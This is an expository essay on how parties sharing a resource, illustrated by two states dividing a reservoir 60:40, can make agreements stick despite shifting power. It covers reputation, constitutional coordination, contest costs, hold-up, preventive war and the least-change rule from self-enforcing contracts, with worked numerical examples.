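Parties can also make their agreement hard to change. Kydland and Prescott suggest that new rules for taxes, spending and money might not take effect until two years after the US Congress passes them. A government tempted by present circumstances would then gain little by changing the rules. North and Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, likewise argue that a rule's economic effects depend greatly on whether the ruler can easily revise it.

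The number of parties who must consent matters too. Suppose nine provinces own equal shares of a reservoir. If a simple majority can change the shares, any five provinces can vote themselves all the water. If a change needs eight votes, eight provinces can still take the ninth's share. Requiring unanimity protects every province but also lets any one block an improvement that the other eight want. The political theorist Jon Elster has also questioned whether those who write such rules have the right to bind other people.

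A threshold works only against a party that accepts that it needs the votes. If A's army seizes the sluices, the treaty's requirement for B's signature won't stop it. The threshold does make it harder for A to present the seizure as a legitimate amendment, but whether that deters A depends on how others would respond to an obvious breach.

### Reputation

B can try to deter a breach by making its future cooperation depend on A's present conduct. Myerson shows how this works with two players who meet twice. In the first meeting, each gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a lone aggressor gets 50 and its victim gets 0. If they never met again, both would be aggressive. In the second meeting, each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the players can plan to be friendly in the second meeting if both were friendly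 in the first, and aggressive otherwise. Aggression in the first meeting then gains a player 20 but loses it 30 later, so it isn't worthwhile if the players value later payoffs at more than two thirds of present ones.

Schelling adds that parties can create future dealings worth protecting by breaking a large exchange into small steps. Two donors might each promise $1 million to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives the same. Neither wants to pay first, but if they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. A and B could similarly exchange favours every month instead of once a decade. A party that deals with many others has more reputation to lose. If A has agreements with five other neighbours, they will notice how it treats B.

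But the punishment in Myerson's example hurts both players. After an act of aggression in the first meeting, each would get 50 if it were forgiven and only 20 if the threat were carried out. If A expects B to forgive, the threat will not deter A.

### Constitutions as conventions

In a large group, people can deter a breach by acting together, provided they expect each other to act. According to Myerson, the political theorist Russell Hardin observed in 1989 that anarchy can be so harmful that founding a state becomes a game with several equilibria. People then have reason to support whichever order they expect others to support. On this view, a constitution works more like the convention of driving on one side of the road than like a contract that somebody enforces.

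In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to limits on officials, treating the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a dam authority takes 4 units of water from each of nine provinces. A province that resists loses 1 more unit, and it gets its 4 units back only if at least four others resist too. A province that resists alone therefore loses 5 units, one that submits loses 4, and one that resists alongside enough others loses 1. Each province wants to resist if it expects at least four others to do so, and to submit otherwise. If the authority expects the provinces to resist together, it has no reason to take the water. The limit on its power is then *self-enforcing*, meaning the parties keep to it without an outside enforcer because none of them gains by breaking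 it.

The provinces also need to agree on what counts as a breach. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that without a central enforcer, people need a shared standard to coordinate how they punish wrongdoing. Myerson (2008) similarly argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a ruler's promises to supporters become credible when the supporters can judge the ruler collectively.

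Fixed shares have an advantage over more flexible rules because breaches are easier to detect. A gauge can show whether A has taken 66 per cent of the water, but people could argue for years about whether A has taken more than a "reasonable" amount. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules for much the same reason, since everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them.

The coordination theory also has problems. Weingast notes that differences among citizens make it hard for them to coordinate without help. In the example, the authority might take water from only three provinces and give some of it to the other six. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* objects that constitutional rules have often had no effect, and suggests that rulers are restrained by their dependence on the administrators who carry out their policies. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The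 Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, offer a way to combine the two views. If everyone knows the law, and knows that everyone else knows it, an administrator can better predict whether colleagues will carry out an unlawful order.

The administrators' version suits A and B better than the citizens' version, because A's government needs engineers to open the sluices and officers to guard them, while B's citizens cannot vote that government out. But such restraints often fail, which is discouraging for A and B, who want to fix their shares for good. In a paper on the American constitution, Weingast and his co-author cite research finding that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years.

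### Staying put for fear of what comes next

Parties may also leave an arrangement alone because they fear that one change would lead to another. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) analyse this possibility in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In one of their examples, an elite rules alone but could share power with the middle class under a constitutional monarchy. Both groups would be better off under the monarchy, partly because the middle class would invest more. But the middle class would then have enough power to introduce full democracy, which it likes best and the elite likes least.

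Suppose the elite gets 10 a year if it rules alone, 12 under a constitutional monarchy and 6 under democracy. If it shares power, it gets 12 for one year and 6 in every year after that. If it values each year at δ times the year before, the average value of sharing power is

12(1 − δ) + 6δ = 12 − 6δ.

This is less than 10 whenever δ is greater than one third, so the elite keeps ruling alone unless it is very impatient, even though both groups would prefer a lasting constitutional monarchy.

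A and B could get stuck in the same way. Suppose a joint board could arrange a better timetable for the water, but A would have a majority on it. B may refuse because it expects the board to vote on the shares next. The 60:40 division would then survive along with the wasteful timetable, so an arrangement's survival is poor evidence that it is a good one. B's fear depends on the first change giving somebody the power to make the second. If the two states adopted the timetable by treaty and each kept its veto, B would have less to worry about.

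### When each division becomes a precedent

A concession can also weaken a party when it leaves the formal rules alone, because the new division becomes the starting point for the next round. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models two players who divide one unit of a perishable good in every period, without end. Each either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half. Their choices lead to one of four results:

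- If one player commits and the other stays flexible, the committed player gets what it demanded and the other gets the rest.
- If both commit to exactly half, each gets half.
- If both commit and their demands add up to more than one unit, they destroy that period's good in the conflict.
- If both stay flexible, they divide the good according to the status quo, which is the last division they actually made.

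Pei assumes that the players are equally patient and equally able to commit. Each extra slice is worth less to a player than the one before, so an even split gives the highest total value. The players base their choices only on the current status quo, regardless of how they reached it.

Suppose first that the status quo does not depend on what the players do. Pei proves that neither player will then commit to demanding less than everything. A player has no reason to bear the cost of committing to its status quo share or less, because it would do better by staying flexible. Once both players know this, any larger demand can succeed only against a flexible opponent, and a player who faces a flexible opponent may as well demand everything. The players' payoffs then add up to at most 1. If the value of a share were its square root, an even split would give them a total of about 1.41.

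The result changes when each period's division becomes the next period's status quo. A flexible player who faces a demand for everything loses its half in that period and starts the next with a status quo share of zero. If it has committed to half, the same demand destroys that period's good but leaves its status quo share at half. Committing therefore protects the player's future share, which can justify the cost. Pei proves that there are equilibria in which very patient players with very low commitment costs demand half in almost all periods.

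To see how stable the even division can be, suppose again that the value of a share is its square root, that commitment costs 0.01, and that the players value each period at 99 per cent of the one before. Pei's equations then imply that, when the status quo is even, each player commits to half about 97.6 per cent of the time and stays flexible about 2.4 per cent. Each demands everything about once in 7,000 periods. The even division breaks down only when one player demands everything while the other is flexible, which happens about once in 150,000 periods. After that, the winner keeps nearly everything almost permanently.

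This is good support for the idea that parties will defend an existing division because they fear the precedent, but only when the shares are equal. In Pei's model, B could not commit to 40 per cent, because the smallest demand it can commit to is half. If the two states started at 60:40, Pei's equilibria would soon take them to 50:50. Pei shows only that such equilibria exist, and the same game has others in which the players waste much of the good. The model also keeps the players equally strong for ever, so it doesn't cover the case that worries B, in which A grows stronger.

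Pei's equilibria avoid the weakness in Myerson's example, where both players would rather forgive a breach than punish it. They are approximately *renegotiation-proof*, meaning there is no situation in which both players could gain much by abandoning their plan together. Pei requires this to hold even at divisions that the players would never reach by following the plan. In Pei's model, a player who loses its half suffers because the other player takes nearly everything. The winner would lose by starting again from an even split, so the loser cannot persuade it to do so.

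### What the parties can undo together

The main objection to commitment is that parties will undo any commitment they all want to undo. If A and B both come to prefer a new division, neither has a reason to hold the other to the old one. Schelling accepts this even for contracts with outsiders, because if everyone with an interest can join the talks, the range of possible bargains is the same as before the contract.

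The objection is right, but the promise can still protect B against one-sided demands, which is the protection that matters most. If A demands 70 units, B will not want to release A from its promise, and A cannot release itself. If a new timetable would help both states, both will gladly consent to the change.

Dutta's model gives some support to this distinction. When Dutta considers only renegotiation-proof equilibria, the delays disappear because both players would rather settle at once. But they still have to agree on a division. If the players would lose an extremely large amount by backing down, only one division remains possible, and it depends on how patient they are and how much each would lose. Renegotiation can thus remove a deadlock that hurts both sides without making the division more equal.

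Parties may fail to undo a commitment even when both regret it. Schelling points out that they can usually undo it in several ways, each with a different outcome. A and B might agree that the old timetable is wasteful but spend years arguing over which new one to adopt.

A can also refuse a change that both states want unless B accepts one that only A wants. Suppose the new timetable would be worth 6 units a year to each state, and A refuses to adopt it unless B also gives up 5 units of water. B would still gain 1 unit overall, so it might agree, and the division would move to 65:35 with B's consent. Schelling's remedy is to restrict the agenda. In tariff talks about cheese and cars, for example, a country can send negotiators with no authority to discuss other goods, so that the other side cannot bring in a threat about a different tariff. B could likewise send delegates who may discuss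 the timetable but not the shares. A would then have to choose between a timetable worth 6 units and no new timetable. But if A has also sent delegates who may not accept a timetable without a larger share, the two states are back in a deadlock.

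## What repeated bargaining costs

If either state can reopen the 60:40 division every year, both will prepare for a dispute every year. They may hire lawyers and hydrologists, seek allies or move troops towards the dam, none of which adds water to the reservoir. Leaving the shares open to renegotiation also affects what the states will build and how willingly they cooperate after they settle.

### Fighting over the same water

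Suppose A could plausibly end up with anything from 50 to 70 units, so that 20 units a year are in dispute. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the models that economists use for such fights. In the best known, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, each party's expected part of the prize equals its part of the total spending. If A spends a and B spends b, both measured in units of water, A can expect to gain

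20a/(a + b) − a.

A will keep spending until one more unit of spending brings in only one more unit of water, which happens when 20b/(a + b)² = 1. B faces the same problem, so the two spend equal amounts. Setting b equal to a gives 20/(4a) = 1, so each state spends 5 units. Together they spend 10, or half the prize. Each expects to win 10 units, which leaves 5 after subtracting what it spent.

With n equal parties and a prize of V, each party spends V(n − 1)/n², so together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Five parties would spend four fifths of it, or 16 of the 20 units.

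A and B would both be better off if they spent nothing and took 10 units each. But if B spent nothing, A could win all 20 units by spending a tiny amount, so an informal understanding not to fight is fragile.

The two states spend less on the fight when they are unequal. If each unit A spends counts as much as three of B's, each state spends 3.75 units and the total falls to 7.5. But B now wins only 5 of the 20 units, which leaves it with 1.25 after subtracting what it spent.

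These figures are benchmarks, because the cost depends on how much spending affects the result. In a version where extra spending has less effect, two equal parties might spend only a quarter of the prize. Real losses are hard to measure. *The social cost of contestable benefits* notes that data are scarce and that people deny having lobbied for privileges. It also argues that the losses are smaller in rich democracies, where those who lobby are usually groups pursuing a collective aim.

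### Lobbying whoever decides

A and B could let a commissioner set the shares each year, but they would then compete for the commissioner's favour. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call the resulting losses *influence costs* in *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* (1990). These include the time people spend trying to sway a decision, any bad decisions that follow, and whatever an organisation gives up to discourage the practice. B might have its best engineers write reports about how badly it needs water instead of repairing canals. The commissioner, knowing why B wrote the reports, might then ignore a real shortage.

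In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) argues that organisations should limit their managers' discretion, especially over decisions that redistribute a lot of wealth but have little effect on the total. Many airlines, for example, let flight attendants choose their routes in order of seniority. The attendants care a lot about who flies to which city, while the airline mostly needs somebody on every flight. Because seniority determines who chooses first, the attendants have no reason to lobby a supervisor.

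The reservoir shares fit this description well, so a commissioner with power over them would attract a lot of lobbying and could do little good. But a better timetable could help both states, so Milgrom's argument supports fixing the shares and leaving the timetable to the commissioner. This works less well if the timetable also favours one side, since the states would then lobby over that instead.

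### Building too little, and building the wrong things

B may not build if A can take the extra water later, as the example of the borrowed money showed. Economists call this problem *hold-up*. A party that expects hold-up may not invest at all, but more often it will invest less than it should.

Suppose that if B spends x units a year on maintenance, the reservoir yields 8√x more units. The pair gains most when B spends 16 units, which yields 32 more. But B does all the spending, so how much it spends depends on how much of the extra water it can keep.

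| B's part of the extra water | B spends | Extra water | Net gain to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Half, after bargaining each year | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 40 per cent, under a fixed 60:40 division | 2.6 | 12.8 | 10.2 |

The last row counts against fixed shares. A fixed percentage protects B from demands for a larger share of the water, but it also gives A 60 per cent of whatever B's spending produces. If the states would otherwise have split the extra water equally, fixing the percentages makes B invest even less. B would invest the right amount if the agreement gave A a fixed 60 units and let B keep the rest. But B would then bear the whole loss in a drought, and A would have no reason to maintain anything.

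Insecure shares can also lead parties to use up what they have. Sutter (2003) notes in *Durable Constitutional Rules and Rent Seeking* that someone with only short-term rights to a mine or forest has little reason to conserve it. If A thinks it may lose part of its share next year, it has a reason to draw down the reservoir now.

Open bargaining can even reward useless investments. If better wells would move the division from 60:40 to 70:30, A would pay up to 10 units a year for wells it never expects to use. Under fixed shares, A would gain nothing from them.

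### Majorities that do not last

When three or more parties decide their shares by majority vote, a majority can always form against whoever did well in the last round. Kalandrakis (2004) studies this in *A Three-Player Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Game*. Suppose three provinces divide 100 units of water each year. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a division. If two of the three accept, it takes effect, and otherwise last year's division stands. Kalandrakis finds an equilibrium in which, eventually, each year's proposer takes all 100 units, however patient the provinces are and whatever division they start from.

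Suppose the three provinces start with equal shares. The first proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers one province just enough water to win its support and leaves the other with nothing. The following year, the province with nothing will support a proposer who wants to take all the water. It gets nothing that year either way, but its position improves once a second province also has nothing, because either of the two can then take everything with the other's vote when it proposes. From then on, whichever province proposes takes all 100 units.

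The provinces waste no water, and each still gets a third on average. But a province that has 100 units one year and none the next can't plant orchards. If the value of a share is its square root, a steady third is worth about 0.58 a year to each province, while a one-in-three chance of getting all the water is worth 0.33.

Repeated bargaining doesn't have to end this way. Pei's model has equilibria in which two players keep equal shares nearly all the time. Pei also describes earlier work by the economist Michael Richter in which a legislature eventually reaches equal shares. Richter's result relies on the players wasting some of the good when the division is unequal, but they might prefer not to waste it when the time comes.

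The provinces could prevent these swings by requiring unanimity, but that can delay agreement. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models talks in which each player can announce beforehand that it will reject anything below a certain share, and the announcement binds it with some probability. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium with inefficient delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of players grows. If a deal needs the consent of all but one player, the delay disappears, because the others can leave out a player who demands too much.

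Miettinen and Vanberg assume that the players get nothing until they agree. If the old division stays in force while the provinces argue, a failure to agree on new shares does much less harm. A unanimity rule can therefore protect existing shares without doing much harm, but it does far more harm when a reservoir can't release any water until the provinces have agreed on that year's division.

### Resentment

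Even when two parties settle quickly, one may feel cheated. Oliver Hart and John Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, propose that a contract shapes what people feel entitled to. If it leaves the price open within a range, each side feels entitled to the best price in that range. A party that gets less may do no more than the contract requires, a response Hart and Moore call *shading*.

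Suppose an agreement lets A's share vary between 60 and 70 units. A feels entitled to 70, and B feels that A should get 60. If they settle at 63, A feels short by 7 units and B by 3. If they settle at 68, A feels short by 2 and B by 8. Their combined grievance is 10 units wherever they settle in that range. If each unit of grievance reduces cooperation by half a unit, through slow repairs or late flood warnings for example, the pair loses 5 units a year. A fixed share removes the range and the grievance with it, provided both sides accepted the share as fair when they signed.

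Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder (2011) tested the theory in *Contracts as Reference Points: Experimental Evidence*. Buyers and sellers signed contracts before they knew what the product would cost to make. The seller's cost was 80 one time in five and 20 otherwise. The buyer valued a good product at 140 and a poor one at 100.

Under a rigid contract, sellers competed in an auction that fixed the price at 75 or less. If the cost turned out to be 80, the buyer and seller could not trade and got 10 each. Under a flexible contract, the auction set only a minimum price, and the buyer chose the final price after learning the cost. The seller then chose the quality. A poor product cost the seller 5 *more* than a good one, so a seller who cared only about money would never supply it.

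Sellers with rigid contracts supplied a poor product about 6 per cent of the time. Those with flexible contracts did so about 25 per cent of the time when the cost was low and 30 per cent when it was high. Yet when the cost was low, sellers with flexible contracts received more on average than those with rigid ones, about 51 compared with 41. They seem to have resented getting less than the buyer could have paid.

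If every seller had supplied a good product, flexible contracts would have earned the buyer and seller a combined 108 on average, and rigid contracts 100, because flexible contracts let them trade even when the cost was high. But each poor product reduced the combined earnings by 45. At the shading rates above, flexible contracts earned about 96 and rigid ones about 98, so shading cancelled out the benefit of flexibility.

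This supports fixed shares, but perhaps not for A and B. In a companion study from 2009, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that the advantage of rigid contracts depended on sellers having competed for them. People seem to accept a fixed price more readily if a market set it. A and B negotiated face to face, and B may resent its 40 units from the start if it thinks it had to accept them because of A's wells.

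### Holding out for a permanent division

Leaving shares open has the drawbacks described above, but fixing them can make the first negotiation much harder, as Fearon (1998) shows in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Other political scientists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon agrees, but adds that states have to settle on terms before they can enforce them. The longer the agreement will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms.

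In Fearon's model, two states can adopt either of two agreements, and cooperation starts only when one side gives in. Suppose A insists on 70:30 and B on 60:40. Until one of them concedes, A has only the 30 units from its wells and B has only 10. The winner gets 10 more units a year permanently than if it had conceded, which is worth 200 units today if the states discount the future by 5 per cent a year.

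Holding out for another year costs A 30 units, because it could have had 60 by conceding. Holding out is worthwhile only if B has at least a 15 per cent chance of conceding that year, since 15 per cent of 200 is 30. Holding out costs B 20 units a year, so B needs a 10 per cent chance that A will concede. In the equilibria where both hold out, they concede at these rates. The chance that one of them concedes is about 25 per cent a year, and the dispute lasts four years on average.

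If the states discount the future by only 1 per cent a year, the prize is worth 1,000 units and the average delay rises to 20 years. If the agreement will last only one year, the prize shrinks with every month of delay, and the same reasoning gives an average delay of two months.

Fearon finds this pattern in real negotiations. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before the American negotiators' authority expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Border disputes and civil wars, in which holding out can mean fighting on, often last for years. States usually agree much faster on a joint intervention in currency markets or a statement about hostages.

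The comparison is rough, as Fearon admits, because nobody can easily measure how much leaders discount the future, and trade rounds are also slow because they are complicated. The model is also restrictive because it allows only two agreements. In standard models, parties who can propose any division and know each other's interests settle at once. But if neither knows how much delay hurts the other, each may hold out to prove that it can withstand a delay. Fearon's model also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately, and he accepts that a focal point may bring agreement sooner.

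Better commitments make the problem worse by giving each side more reason to hold out for good terms. A and B have little to gain by holding out if they expect any agreement to collapse within a year, but much more if they expect it to last a century. Principals who compete to set an AI's objective permanently would have the same incentive to hold out.

### When one fight costs less than many

In the equilibria where both states hold out, each expects to do no better than if it had conceded at once. A expects the equivalent of 60 units a year and B the equivalent of 30, so together they lose the equivalent of 10 of the reservoir's 100 units a year. Over all future years, that loss is worth 200 units today. If they held out over a new agreement every year, they would lose the 60-unit surplus for two months each time, which is also 10 units a year. The permanent agreement therefore moves the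 loss to the beginning without reducing it.

In *Enduring Rents*, Aidt and Hillman (2008) reach the same conclusion about spending on contests for privileges, such as monopolies, that a government may later reassign. If spending rises in proportion to the prize, one large fight over a permanent privilege uses as much in today's terms as a small fight every year over a privilege that lasts a year, and the same is true for any duration in between. If A and B fought over their 20 units and the result had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, they would fight about once a decade and spend 69 units on each fight, and the total would still be worth 200.

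The table compares yearly fights with three versions of a single fight, using Tullock's model and a discount of 5 per cent a year.

| | Spent in the first year | Spent in each later year | Total in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight over 20 units every year | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| One fight over 20 units a year for good | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The same fight, but neither state can spend more than 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
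| One fight over only 2 units a year for good | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first two rows have the same total, so avoiding repeated fights is not enough to justify fixed shares, but avoiding the other losses from open shares may be. If yearly bargaining also causes resentment that takes 5 units a year from the states, they lose 300 units in all, compared with 200 from the single fight. But the first generation bears the whole loss from a single fight, instead of each generation bearing the losses from its own fights as it would with yearly bargaining.

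The third row shows what happens when spending can't keep up with the prize. A short conference with small delegations might limit spending in this way, or the states may be unable to raise more money. Aidt and Hillman show that in such cases longer-lasting rights reduce the proportion of the prize that is wasted. But longer-lasting rights can also increase waste. If each state's case carries as much weight without any spending as 5 units of spending would give it, neither state finds it worthwhile to spend anything on a yearly fight over 20 units, but the permanent fight still costs 190. Proposing a permanent settlement can therefore start a fight over a dispute that the states would otherwise have ignored.

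Fixed shares look most promising in the last row. Suppose everyone now regards 60:40 as the obvious division, and the states disagree only about 2 units that leak from a canal. In twenty years, population changes may have made several other divisions look just as natural. A and B can avoid many wasteful fights by fixing their shares now, while they have little to fight over. They gain much less if they wait until 60:40 is no longer the obvious division.

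It also helps if the people who would gain from reopening the shares can't take part in the first fight. Sutter models consumers who lobby for a constitutional ban on the favours that interest groups seek. Making the ban last two periods doesn't in itself reduce lobbying, because both sides have more at stake and spend more. But if different groups will seek favours in the second period, they can't yet lobby against the ban, and today's groups have no reason to do it for them. In Sutter's calculations this can cut expected lobbying by almost half, though it makes little difference when consumers are very badly organised. Similarly, if neither A nor B knows which of them would benefit from open shares in thirty years, neither has much reason to fight for them now.

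A rule has to discourage challenges as well as survive them. Sutter notes that Americans have amended their constitution only 27 times in more than two centuries, while courts review government actions almost every day. If A challenges the 60:40 division every year and always loses, the shares stay fixed but the states still spend resources on the disputes.

Finally, the parties' relative strength affects whether they would both accept a fixed division. When A and B are equally strong, each wins 10 of the disputed 20 units in a yearly fight but spends 5, so both would gain by fixing the shares at 10 each. A prefers fighting to this equal split once its spending counts more than about 2.4 times as much as B's. If it counts three times as much, A keeps 11.25 units after its spending, which is more than the 10 it would get from the split. Both states would still gain from any division that gave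 A between 11.25 and 18.75 of the disputed units. Avoiding the spending is therefore a reason for them to agree on a new division, but it doesn't give A a reason to keep the equal one.

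## How far power can shift before fixed shares break

If A becomes strong enough, it will do better by fighting for the reservoir than by keeping its 60 units. But fighting is wasteful for both states, so a division can survive for some time after it stops matching their strength. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives a simple way to calculate how far power can shift before one state does better by fighting.

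### Divisions that neither state would fight over

Suppose the winner of a war would keep the whole reservoir for good, and A would win with probability p. The war would also cost A the equivalent of a fraction cA of the reservoir, and B a fraction cB. A can then expect p − cA from fighting, so it won't fight if its share is at least that large. B can expect 1 − p − cB, so it won't fight if A's share is no more than p + cB. Neither state gains by going to war over A's share x as long as

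p − cA ≤ x ≤ p + cB.

If each state's costs are 0.10, the 60:40 division holds for any p from 0.50 to 0.70. At 0.71, A would expect 61 units from a war after subtracting its costs, and at 0.49, B would expect 41.

The range is as wide as the two states' costs combined, because those costs are what they save by not fighting. If each state's costs doubled to 0.20, the division would survive any p from 0.40 to 0.80. The split of costs between the states determines where the range lies. If a war would cost A only 0.02 and B 0.18, the range would be as wide as before, but 60:40 would survive only while p stayed between 0.42 and 0.62. B's protection against a stronger A therefore depends only on what a war would cost A.

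A fixed division can fail even if neither army changes, because the value of what the states are fighting over can rise. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to that value. Suppose a long drought doubles the value of water, while a war would do as much damage as before. Each state's costs fall from 0.10 to 0.05 of the reservoir's value, and a 60:40 division holds only if the first state's chance of winning a war is between 0.55 and 0.65.

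### What happens when B refuses

A would not go to war to change any division in the range, but it might still get more by making demands. If p is 0.60, B would rather let A have 69 units than fight. Whether A can take advantage of this depends on what happens if B refuses.

Powell (2006) describes a game in *War as a Commitment Problem* that he and Fearon had both developed in the 1990s. If the talks fail and nobody attacks, the old division stays in force. A therefore cannot credibly threaten war to get 69 units, because it gets 60 by backing down and can expect only 50 from fighting. The threat becomes credible only once p exceeds 0.70, and B then offers just enough to make A indifferent between accepting and fighting.

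In another of Fearon's models, A takes the water it wants, and B must either accept this or go to war. In a single round of that game, A could take nearly 70 units even though p had not changed.

A and B's situation is like Powell's game if A must overpower B's guards to change the flow, and like Fearon's if A controls the upstream sluices. Fixed shares therefore protect B across the whole range only if A must start a war to change them. If A can quietly open a gate, B also needs one of the commitments described earlier, such as a concrete weir or an outside enforcer.

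### Fighting before power shifts

B may also start a war if it expects to become weaker. Fearon argues that a declining state starts such a *preventive war* because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The more common explanation is that it fears an attack.

Suppose p is 0.60 this year and will be 0.70 from next year on. Each state would lose the equivalent of 10 units a year from a war, and values each year at 95 per cent of the one before. If B fights now, it can expect the equivalent of 30 units a year. If it waits, and A can take as much as B would tolerate, A will take 80 units from next year and leave B with 20. A could try to prevent the war by giving B all of this year's water, but that would bring B's average only to

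0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24.

B therefore fights, although both states would have preferred to keep 60:40 for good. If A could credibly promise to keep it, B would expect 40 units a year and have no reason to fight. This is a strong argument for fixed shares, because A would gain nothing by going to war over 60:40 even when p reached 0.70, the very edge of the range.

The promise stops being believable if A will become too strong. Suppose p will rise to 0.90. A could then expect 80 units a year from a war and would not settle for less, which would leave B at most 20 units a year from next year. Even if B got all of this year's water, it would again average only 24 units a year, so it would rather fight now for 30.

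Powell generalises this reasoning. The declining party fights if the other party's power will grow, in a single period, by more than the total that the two would save by not fighting. For very patient states with the costs used here, that means

(next year's p) − (this year's p) > cA + cB = 0.20.

With a discount of 5 per cent a year, p would have to rise from 0.60 to about 0.84 to make war certain, because A can offer B all of the first year's water.

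The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. The table assumes that p rises steadily from 0.60 to 0.90, and that A's share stays at 60 until A would rather fight, then rises only enough to keep A from fighting.

| Time that the rise takes | B's average units a year if it accepts | B's average units a year if it fights now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21 | 30 |
| 10 years | 26 | 30 |
| 30 years | 33 | 30 |

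B accepts the slow rise because it gets 40 units for another ten years and cares less about the more distant losses. In the ten-year case, A could still avoid a war by giving B much more than 40 units in the early years, but strictly fixed shares would forbid this and could therefore cause the war they were supposed to prevent.

Fearon finds some of this reasoning behind the First World War. German leaders worried that Russia was becoming stronger and would put more pressure on Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody would have expected it to keep that promise once it was strong enough to break it. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't think it caused the war alone, partly because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

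### Agreements that either party may leave

The calculations so far assume that A's power rises and then stays high. But power can also fall again, and economists have studied what two parties should agree on when their alternatives keep changing and either can leave.

*Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) considers a firm and a worker who can each end their contract without penalty. The firm can then hire someone else, and the worker can take another job, at a market wage that varies randomly. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so both can gain from a steady wage. But if the market wage rises far above the contract wage, the worker will leave, and if it falls far below, the firm will end the contract.

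They show that in the best contract that neither side would break, each market wage has its own interval of acceptable contract wages. The contract wage stays the same while it is inside the current interval, and otherwise moves only as far as the nearest edge. Suppose the interval extends 10 above and below the market wage, and both wages start at 100. If the market wage rises to 130, the contract wage rises to 120. If the market wage then drops to 115, the contract wage stays at 120.

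Under the *least-change rule*, shares stay constant until a party would rather leave, then change only enough to keep that party in.

To see why this is the best that A and B can do, suppose again that the value of a share is its square root. If A gets 60 units one year and 70 the next, its shares are worth 7.746 + 8.367 = 16.113 in total, ignoring the discount. With 65 units in both years, A would get 16.125. B would also gain, because two years at 35 units are worth 11.832, compared with 11.802 for one year at 40 and one at 30. Whenever the shares change, both states could gain by smoothing them out, unless this would make one of them leave. The shares should therefore move only to keep a state from leaving, and only as far as necessary, because any further change wastes value the states could have shared.

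Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, prove a more general version for households that share their incomes to protect each other from bad years. They show that an efficient agreement keeps the ratio of what an extra unit of income is worth to each household as constant as possible. Keeping the ratio constant amounts to keeping each household's weight in a joint objective constant. If the reservoir's total yield varied, constant weights could still give changing percentages, because a state that suffered more from shortages would get a larger percentage in a dry year.

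### Applying the least-change rule

Suppose A's chance of winning a war rises to 0.80. A can then expect 80 units from fighting, minus 10 in costs, so its share has to rise to 70 to keep it from going to war.

If B insisted on 60:40, A would fight. A could expect the equivalent of 70 units from war, the same as from the concession, but B could expect only 10 instead of 30, so B would bear the whole loss from its refusal. Once power shifts beyond the range, a fixed share therefore does most harm to the party it was meant to protect.

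The next table shows A's share as A's power rises and falls. It compares the least-change rule, a rule that returns the share to 60 whenever possible, and a rule that always matches the share to A's chance of winning.

| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that neither would fight over | Least-change rule | Return to 60 if possible | Match A's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50–70 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
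| 0.70 | 60–80 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 70–90 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 65–85 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| 0.60 | 50–70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.45 | 35–55 | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.60 | 50–70 | 55 | 60 | 60 |

These figures simplify the theory. A state that expects a higher share later would accept a little less now, so the exact limits depend on what both states expect.

Under the least-change rule, A keeps 70 units even after its chance of winning has fallen back to 0.60. This may look unfair to B, but A would need a larger share while it was strong if everyone knew that its share would drop back to 60 as soon as possible. Ligon and colleagues show that a party tempted to leave will accept less today if it expects to keep some of its gains later.

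The shares therefore depend on past power as well as present power. In the table, A's chance of winning is 0.60 three times, but its share is 60, then 70, then 55. *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000) finds a similar pattern in a model of political parties whose strength changes over time. A ruling party's share depends partly on whether it has been stronger than it is now at any point since it last came to power.

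Suppose only A can leave, because B is too weak ever to fight. A's share would still rise to 70 when its chance of winning reached 0.80, but nothing would bring it down afterwards, so each new peak in A's power could raise its share permanently. In a survey of labour contracts, Thomas and Worrall report considerable empirical support for models in which only one side is free to leave.

Ligon and colleagues tested their two-sided version on data from three Indian villages. They compared households' consumption with the predictions of several models, including one in which villagers shared all their risks and another in which they helped each other but ignored past transfers. The model with the least-change rule made the best predictions in all three villages, and it could fully explain how households' consumption changed when their incomes did. But it was worse at explaining differences in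 average consumption between households, because richer ones consumed less than it predicted.

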